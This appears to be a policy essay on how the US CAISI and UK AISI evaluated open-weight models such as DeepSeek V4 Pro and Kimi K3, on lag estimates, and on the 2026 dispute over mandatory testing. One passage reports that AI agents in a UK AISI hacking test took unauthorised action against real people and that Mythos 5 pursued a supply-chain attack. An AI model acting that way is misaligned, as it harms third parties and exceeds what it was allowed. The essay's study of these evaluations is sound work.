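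CAISI's later evaluations are evidence against a crude version of this suspicion. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and it found in May 2026 that another Chinese model was usually cheaper than its American rival. Neither document contains a statement from the Secretary. CAISI also addressed danger more directly in later work such as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking.

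A proposal published by Just Security would give these tests more force. The government would work with American developers, both open and closed, to write standards on jailbreaking, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment. Any model that passed, whatever its origin, would count as safe. NIST could issue the standards but not make them binding. The jailbreaking standard would be awkward for open developers, including American ones, because a pass would not cover the modified copies that users make.

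### Kimi K2 Thinking and the same eight benchmarks

CAISI's methods were consistent at first. In its next published evaluation, in November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with the same methods as in the DeepSeek report. It listed the model's scores on eight benchmarks beside those of models it had evaluated earlier, for direct comparison. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in agentic hacking and software engineering.

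CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models scored the same on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Another tester might have considered that 14-point difference more than modest, and readers can judge for themselves because CAISI published the scores.

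CAISI used an expanded set of questions on political content and warned against comparing the results with September's. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and about 7% in English, so a tester who used only English would have found little censorship. CAISI reported nothing on political content when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, and Khanna later complained about this kind of omission.

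### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI combined many tests into one measure using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be more able than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so raw percentages can mislead. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

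In the simple version that CAISI chose, the probability *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, here from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then converts ability to a scale like chess ratings, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

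The formula assumes that each model has one general ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming doesn't fit this assumption, and its estimated ability depends on how much of each subject the tester includes.

Suppose an open model solves 80% of the tasks on a public benchmark and 50% on a secret one, and every task has a difficulty of 0. Turning the formula round gives θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), so its ability is 1.39 on the public benchmark and 0 on the secret one. Suppose also that the best closed model today has an ability of 2 and that the closed frontier has been rising by 0.2 a month. The open model's lag is then the distance from 2 divided by 0.2:

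| Tasks in the evaluation | Share solved | Estimated ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 80% | 1.39 | 3 months |
| Three public for each secret one | 72.5% | 0.97 | 5 months |
| Equal numbers | 65% | 0.62 | 7 months |
| Secret only | 50% | 0 | 10 months |

Nothing about the open model differs between the rows. CAISI's published scores for V4 Pro show the same kind of unevenness:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Held out? |
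|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | No |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | No |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | No |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | No |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | Yes |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience. An assessor who used only those four tests would have estimated that V4 Pro was less than three months behind.

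### The trouble with secret questions

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep from the public. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of 16.5 points on these two and little more than 1 point on the seven public ones. Someone who distrusts CAISI will notice that DeepSeek's worst results came mostly from tests outsiders can't inspect. Hartford had already complained in 2025 that nobody could reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks.

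CAISI uses unpublished benchmarks because they are uncontaminated, so a high score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. This protection depends on keeping the questions secret, which also prevents critics from checking for bad questions or for tasks that happen to suit American models.

The pattern in V4 Pro's scores has at least two possible explanations besides bias. DeepSeek may have trained the model with public benchmarks in mind, or the held-out tests may be harder in ways that expose a real weakness. The hacking test supports the second explanation because it is public and V4 Pro still trailed by 14 points. This evidence is somewhat weak, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the full score.

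The mathematics contests also give little information about models this strong. In item response theory, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with a 50% chance is nearly nine times as informative as one with a 97% chance. The public tests may therefore have missed a gap that appeared on the harder ones.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from the team that made the WeirdML benchmark, finds a similar pattern from outside government. It estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that owners of private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger. CAISI largely avoided this problem because it ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware without an outside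 host and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them for their results. It gave equal weight to five fields and to each benchmark within a field. These are sensible precautions, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published the list beforehand, so outsiders can't verify its claim. The weighting also made ARC-AGI-2 unusually influential. As the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks, it accounted for about a fifth of the total. However, ARC-AGI-2 is controlled by the independent ARC Prize Foundation, and PortBench is the only benchmark that requires trusting CAISI alone.

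By July, CAISI had changed its set of benchmarks. For its report on GLM-5.2, it added a hacking benchmark and dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, without explaining why. GLM-5.2 scored within 3 points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December. GLM-5.2's better hacking may account for some of this difference, and the removal of ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, may account for the rest. CAISI could settle this by publishing the July estimate for both models with and without ARC-AGI-2.

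### One American model in the cost comparison

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded all others because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. The match was reasonable, since GPT-5.4 mini's overall rating of 749 was close to V4 Pro's 800.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left the two held-out tests out of the comparison because its cost method could not yet handle PortBench's scoring and a technical fault had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2.

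The filter, if anything, put DeepSeek at a disadvantage, because it removed the expensive American models that V4 Pro would most easily have undercut. Even so, a comparison with one rival reflects that rival's prices more than the price of American AI in general. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but about 23% less for output, so which model is cheaper depends on how much input and output a task requires. CAISI also used DeepSeek's own prices, although anyone can host the weights and charge a different price.

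The 2025 finding that American AI was 35% cheaper had also relied on one small OpenAI model. CAISI used a similar comparison both times and published the result when it favoured DeepSeek.

### Why Epoch AI's figure is four months

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is half as long. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months. Epoch works for several closed laboratories, but its figure is the more favorable of the two estimates for open models.

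What each organisation compares doesn't seem to explain the difference. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI made the same comparison and found an average lag of seven months since 2023 (with a range from 4 to 14), close to CAISI's eight. But that average mostly reflects earlier years. The leading open models in Epoch's data for early 2026 were Chinese, from companies such as Moonshot AI, and China's best model must be at least as good as its best open model. China's recent lag on Epoch's index therefore can't be much more than four months either.

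The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference. Epoch's index uses far more benchmarks than CAISI's, so poor DeepSeek results on two of them would affect it less. Epoch also averages over several months and several leading models, whereas CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 concerns one model.

The estimated lag between Chinese and American models also depends on whether a model is matched to the rival with the nearest score. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Matching Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5, the closer of the two, gives a lag of eight months, but Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded Kimi K2.6's score only five months earlier. Linear interpolation between the two American models gives about seven months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is also wide, running from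 below GPT-5's score to slightly above GPT-5.5's.

The estimates can vary widely even for one model, such as GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate for GLM-5.2, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
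| CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |

CAISI doesn't always estimate a longer lag than other evaluators do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3, whereas CAISI's July result for GLM-5.2 implies about four months. The models and dates differ, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that CAISI consistently exaggerates the American lead.

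All these figures measure how long an open model took to catch up with a closed one. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from how long open models will take to match today's closed frontier. Defenders who want time to prepare need the second figure, and a past lag of eight months doesn't guarantee them another eight months.

How far a model lags behind the frontier also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models when Epoch had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

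## The UK institute and the joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The same month, it and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published the results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The test therefore resembled the pre-release check that some safety advocates want, although neither institute could have blocked the release.

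UK AISI describes open models more warmly than its American partner does. CAISI has called Chinese models "adversary AI", whereas AISI's 2025 blog post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation". In the post, AISI also shared the worry that a release can't be undone.

### Staff, conflict rules and money

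Several of UK AISI's leaders come from closed laboratories. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, worked at Google DeepMind. None of the leaders the institute lists is described as coming from a company that mainly develops open models. The wider staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

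The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who owned shares in several AI companies when the government appointed him in June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and two smaller companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He also arranged to make no personal profit from his stake in Stability AI, which is known for releasing the weights of its image generators. These terms cover interests on both sides of the dispute over open models. Hogarth kept his job at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within UK AISI's scope.

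The public has seen only a summary of this agreement. Munby (2023), a letter from the department's most senior official to a House of Lords committee, describes the signed statement as too commercially sensitive to publish. Munby also wrote that the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy covers all appointments, and that its usual rules on outside jobs apply when people leave. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a rule on former laboratory staff who test their old employer's competitors.

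Members of Parliament have questioned whether recusal is always enough. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 but planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal. The letter concerns ARIA, but the ministers' answer would also be relevant to UK AISI.

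UK AISI gets £66 million a year from the government and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't need credits from OpenAI, which METR needed to run a large investigation. It does need companies to let it test closed models before release, and they can refuse. There is little sign that this has made it lenient. It has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. CEPA, a think tank, reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. Such testing helps closed laboratories more than open ones, because a closed laboratory can also fix weaknesses that testers discover after release.

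### Inspect and what UK AISI leaves unpublished

In April 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to use and modify. A tester writes a set of tasks and decides which tools the model may use. Inspect runs the model on the tasks, then compares the results with a fixed answer or has another AI model grade them. That November UK AISI added dozens of ready-made tests. Developers of open-weight models can therefore use the same software as the government before releasing a model, and critics can rerun a published test to check the reported score.

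CEPA is too generous in crediting UK AISI with publishing its methods and findings on Inspect, because sharing the software doesn't reveal the questions in a private test or the results of an unpublished one. In January 2026 Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, although UK AISI had tested 22 models whose names it withheld. The institute has since published results for several named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. As with CAISI, outsiders therefore can't tell which results are missing.

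UK AISI has been more candid about the limits of its methods. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in October 2024, said the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. AISI's researchers wanted eventually to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which test results would cross them, but the institute doesn't appear to have published such a threshold for releasing weights.

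UK AISI has also disclosed an embarrassing failure: in 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. An open-source advocate could reasonably worry about the institute's competence, but would have had no way to raise the matter if the institute had not disclosed the incident.

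### Close to the prime minister, without legal powers

UK AISI describes itself as part of the science department, with backing from the prime minister's office. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung held the adviser post until the end of September 2026 while also serving as the institute's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). As adviser she worked on economic growth as well as security, and the AI minister thanked her for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. She was therefore helping both to attract AI investment and to run the body that tests AI companies' products. This is less blatant than CAISI's formal duty to promote American dominance in standards, but it raises a similar concern.

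Ministers can also change what the institute works on. When they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the institute announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the turn towards defence and national security.

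The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, assessed UK AISI in a report of July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report found that UK AISI has world-class technical ability but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to any regulator that could act on its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models, set conditions for public release and step in when someone finds a harm.

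This would give measuring and permitting to different bodies, but many open-source advocates would still object to the regulator. They might reasonably consider UK AISI's lack of power a reason to cooperate with it, since a developer that shares a model early risks bad publicity but not a ban. An earlier Ada Lovelace report also gives them an argument against deciding by test score alone. It concluded that evaluations can't establish on their own whether a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

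### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

UK AISI also does research with people who build open models. In 2025 it worked with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford on safeguards that might keep working after a model's weights are released. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't achieve this. UK AISI's researchers write that even methods designed to resist tampering can fail within minutes of further training on a few dozen examples.

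The collaborators instead removed text related to biological threats before training, so that the model would never learn it. For their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material through fine-tuning. Filtering was more than ten times as effective against this as defences added after training, and it did no significant harm to the models' other abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

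This supports 1a3orn's hope that developers could leave virology out, and is more encouraging than OpenAI's partial filtering for gpt-oss. But later work by UK AISI suggests that the result depends on the kind of model. In October 2026, the institute reported on open-weight models that process proteins rather than ordinary language. Filtering removed the intended abilities without much effect on their other abilities, but the removal did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Hacking would probably also be harder to filter out, because so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

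This research gives open-source advocates a way to release a model that an assessor might otherwise want to block. It also shows that EleutherAI, a well-known open research group, will work with UK AISI, a government institute, though this doesn't mean EleutherAI has agreed to accept the institute's judgment of anyone's model.

### A lag of four to seven months in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-July 2026, estimated the lag using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. The other was a group of simulated computer networks that a model had to attack from start to finish.

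On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the main simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed, because it had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

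The headline range leaves out the result from the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it came out. That result implies a lag of more than seven months. A critic who thinks governments exaggerate the danger of open models could object to the omission, but UK AISI states the result openly and gives a fair reason for relying more on the short tasks, which is that there are many more of them.

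UK AISI also didn't adapt its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly and might have overstated their lag. Its 2025 figures come from unpublished internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed. CAISI separately estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2's hacking. Its agreement with UK AISI is mildly reassuring because UK AISI has no duty to promote American models.

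The estimate also ignores price. An attempt at the simulated network used up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, this cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help a lot if the model occasionally gets past a difficult step, but not if it always gets stuck there.

### What the joint test measured

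UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and "The Last Ones", the main simulated network from UK AISI's lag estimate.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is told where a flaw is and has to build a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it completes, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

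| | ExploitBench score | Full code execution, out of 41 | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |

The scores to one decimal place come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with the six and seven out of ten that the most capable closed models had achieved.

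The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that companies put around a model to block dangerous requests. If the filters had blocked a task, the model would have failed it whatever its ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so switching the filters off was the right choice for comparing the models' abilities.

The comparison is less useful for estimating misuse because the public can use the American models only with the filters on, while anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets its full ability. The 44-point difference on ExploitBench therefore probably exaggerates how much more help a criminal could get from the American models.

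GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for judging what the release would add, because people could already download it. Kimi K3 beat it by about 8 points on ExploitBench and by 6 steps on the network. The assessment therefore supports both the headline that Kimi K3 is far behind the frontier and the headline that it is the best open-weight model at hacking so far. The institutes put the first at the top of their summary and the second below it.

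They didn't name the leading American models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly. They also described the results as a comparison of American and Chinese models, whereas UK AISI's own study compared closed models with open ones. Because the published comparison includes no American open-weight model, readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models being Chinese rather than open-weight.

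### How little one success in ten establishes

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts proves that it can complete the simulated attack, but is very weak evidence of how often it would. The standard 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, and any rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 3%, and if it were 45%, the chance of one success or none would be about 2%.

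If the success rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding again. That chance would be 65% at a rate of 10%, and over 99% at 45%.

If an assessor had a rule against releasing any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time, Kimi K3's result would not show whether it passed. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts in 38% of such tests. With 10 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between about 5% and 18%, and the model would pass.

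The average number of steps is more informative because even failed attempts contribute to it. It leaves little doubt that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models on this network. The zero on full code execution also points to a real difference, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 can never achieve it. If Kimi K3 had a 5% chance of success on each of the 41 tasks, it would fail them all about 12% of the time.

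### What the test left open

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary and said that Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited which tests they could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. They ran no biology tests, so their assessment does not show whether Kimi K3 could help someone make a virus.

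The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The network's designers had also built in a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. It is unknown whether it could also get through a well-defended one.

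The joint assessment's largest gap concerns what people could do with the weights. It doesn't report any worst-case fine-tuning, which UK AISI's researchers had called "a crucial step for open-weight releases" in 2025. Even without fine-tuning, Kimi K3 might have got further with longer attempts at the network. The testers stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, and other UK AISI research has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. The limit could matter more than usual for Kimi K3, which thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, described as slow and apparently "hungry for tokens".

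The Decoder offers an explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples for Kimi K3 to learn from. If this is right, Kimi K3 may have the general programming ability that hacking requires but little training in hacking, which someone with the weights could add by fine-tuning. However, OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning had improved gpt-oss's hacking only slightly. The accusation is also disputed, and critics point out that the government published no access logs or other evidence for it.

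UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence. As of 25 November, UK AISI's blog listed no such test. The public record therefore still covers only the model that Moonshot hosted, not any modified versions people may have made since the release.

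The institutes also set no threshold score for release, and didn't say whether they would have compared Kimi K3's score with that of GLM-5.2 or the leading closed models. If Kimi K3 had reached step 28 of the network attack, they could have published a more worrying report, but neither institute had a rule that would have required it to recommend keeping the weights private.

### Whether people trusted the reassuring result

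The American government treated the assessment as good news for the country's competitive position. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that it showed Kimi K3 was still behind America's leading models. He said little about Kimi K3's lead over every earlier open model. He was promoting American industry, as he had when discussing DeepSeek in 2025, but this time the finding he liked also suited people who think the danger from open models is exaggerated.

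Opponents of a ban on Chinese models could cite the same low scores. A week after Kimi K3 became available, a Semafor columnist wrote that it didn't compare with the top models at finding security weaknesses and that Chinese open models didn't yet seem able to do much damage. He considered a ban futile and wanted people to prepare for stronger models instead. He cited early technical impressions rather than the joint test, so his column isn't evidence that he trusted the institutes.

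Safety advocates had already said similar things. Before the joint test, thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, and probably six. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew attention to UK AISI's more worrying result, opening *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) with the narrowing gap in hacking. He was writing three days before the Kimi K3 assessment came out, so he could not have cited it.

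In *Copying the Brakes*, the anonymous blogger just a tourist thought that almost everyone else had ignored the joint test of Kimi K3. The assessment came out at about the same time as an industry letter defending open weights, which got far more attention. The blogger pointed out that the letter's supporters and Anthropic had both asked for safety testing of sufficiently capable models, yet neither camp showed much interest in this test. The results were awkward for both, because Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution weakened the case for an urgent ban, while its one complete network attack made it harder to call the model harmless.

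No open-source advocate appears to have attacked the Kimi K3 assessment as Eric Hartford attacked the DeepSeek one, perhaps partly because the Kimi K3 conclusion was more welcome. But the Kimi K3 assessment also had a British co-author, dealt only with hacking and contained no warning from the Commerce Secretary, so critics had less to object to. These differences make it impossible to tell how much the reassuring result mattered. Advocates also had nothing to lose by accepting the assessment, since Moonshot could release the weights whatever the institutes found.

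## The 2026 dispute over mandatory testing of open models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, four days after the British and American institutes published their joint test. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, as Feng reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). By then, the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found they had stolen American technology through distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

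Technology companies responded with an open letter, and Anthropic responded to the letter. Both opposed a ban, but they disagreed about whether the government should require developers to test powerful open models before releasing them.

### What the letter and Anthropic's reply leave out

The first version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed that weekend. Anthropic was then the most prominent company that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

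The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a broad community of researchers can find and fix flaws. They favour testing in general terms, praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and ask policymakers to invest in shared evaluation tools. But they don't say who should test models, what threshold should apply or what should happen to a model that fails.

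They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a phrase whose vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. It could include harms demonstrated in a controlled trial, in which case a test before release could justify keeping the weights private. It could also mean only harms that someone has already suffered, but then release would always have to come first, which would be a poor rule for a model that might help to start a pandemic.

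Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before models are released, with an exemption for less capable models. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He worried that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond.

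Amodei wanted pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing how much a model can help an attacker would answer only half of this one, because someone would also have to measure how much the model speeds up the development of vaccines and other defences.

Amodei thought his proposal was "close to a consensus". The signatories might well agree that someone should evaluate powerful models, but neither they nor Amodei said who would run the tests, who would set the threshold or whether a failed test would block a release. A law could make testing mandatory and require the developer only to publish the results. Many open-source advocates could accept that but would oppose a law that required models to pass before release.

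### "A DMV for AI"

The argument became more personal in mid-August. On a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said anything like it. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he used fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. After Amodei defended himself online, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He was referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans get driving licences, whose queues people joke about.

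Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints. He was answering a post in which Amodei had written that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most capable models.

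These exemptions protect different developers, and each has its own weakness:

| What qualifies for an exemption | Who benefits | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low revenue | Startups, universities and nonprofits | A powerful model from a startup that has raised a lot of money but earned little |
| Low training cost | Small teams and people who adapt existing models | A model trained cheaply on a stronger model's outputs |
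| Low capability | Anyone whose model is weak | Few, but someone has to measure the capability first |

Amodei's defence holds for small developers. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had warned against burdening startups and academia, and Amodei's July statement suggested exempting much the same groups. The defence doesn't help an open developer that approaches the frontier. Meta would not qualify for an exemption on any of the three grounds if it trained a leading model, and a university consortium that did so would lose at least the exemption for low capability.

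The queue Sacks described could also form. If an office can test 12 models a year and developers submit 15, the backlog grows by three a year, and after four years a new model waits a year to be tested. The remedy is more testers, or a deadline after which the developer can release the model anyway. A June draft of the Great American AI Act would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is ten times its current budget.

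The objection about China is harder to answer. No American rule could have delayed Kimi K3, and Amodei himself wrote that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Without China's participation, a one-month review would put American open-weight developers a month further behind Moonshot. It would not widen the gap between open and closed American models if both were delayed equally, but Nathan Lambert expects reviews of open models to take longer.

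Kahn took Amodei's side. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, although he granted that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison counts against the claim that regulation must destroy competition. However, an inspector can close a restaurant that turns out to be dangerous, while an assessor can't withdraw an open model after its release and so would have to be stricter beforehand.

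### What the companies sell

Closed laboratories have a financial interest in restrictions on free competitors. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion. If free models took a twentieth of that, the company would lose more than $3 billion a year. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal.

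The letter's signatories have commercial interests too, and many of them sell what people need to run an open model. Microsoft's copy of the letter from August adds the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host open models for paying customers. When the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains.

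In a hypothetical example, a business pays a closed laboratory $100 a month, and the laboratory spends $40 of it on computing. The business then switches to an open model that costs $45 for the same usage, including $40 for computing. If the lower price leads the business to double its usage, it spends $90 a month, including $80 on computing. The laboratory has lost a customer, and the companies that supply chips and servers have doubled their sales from this business's usage.

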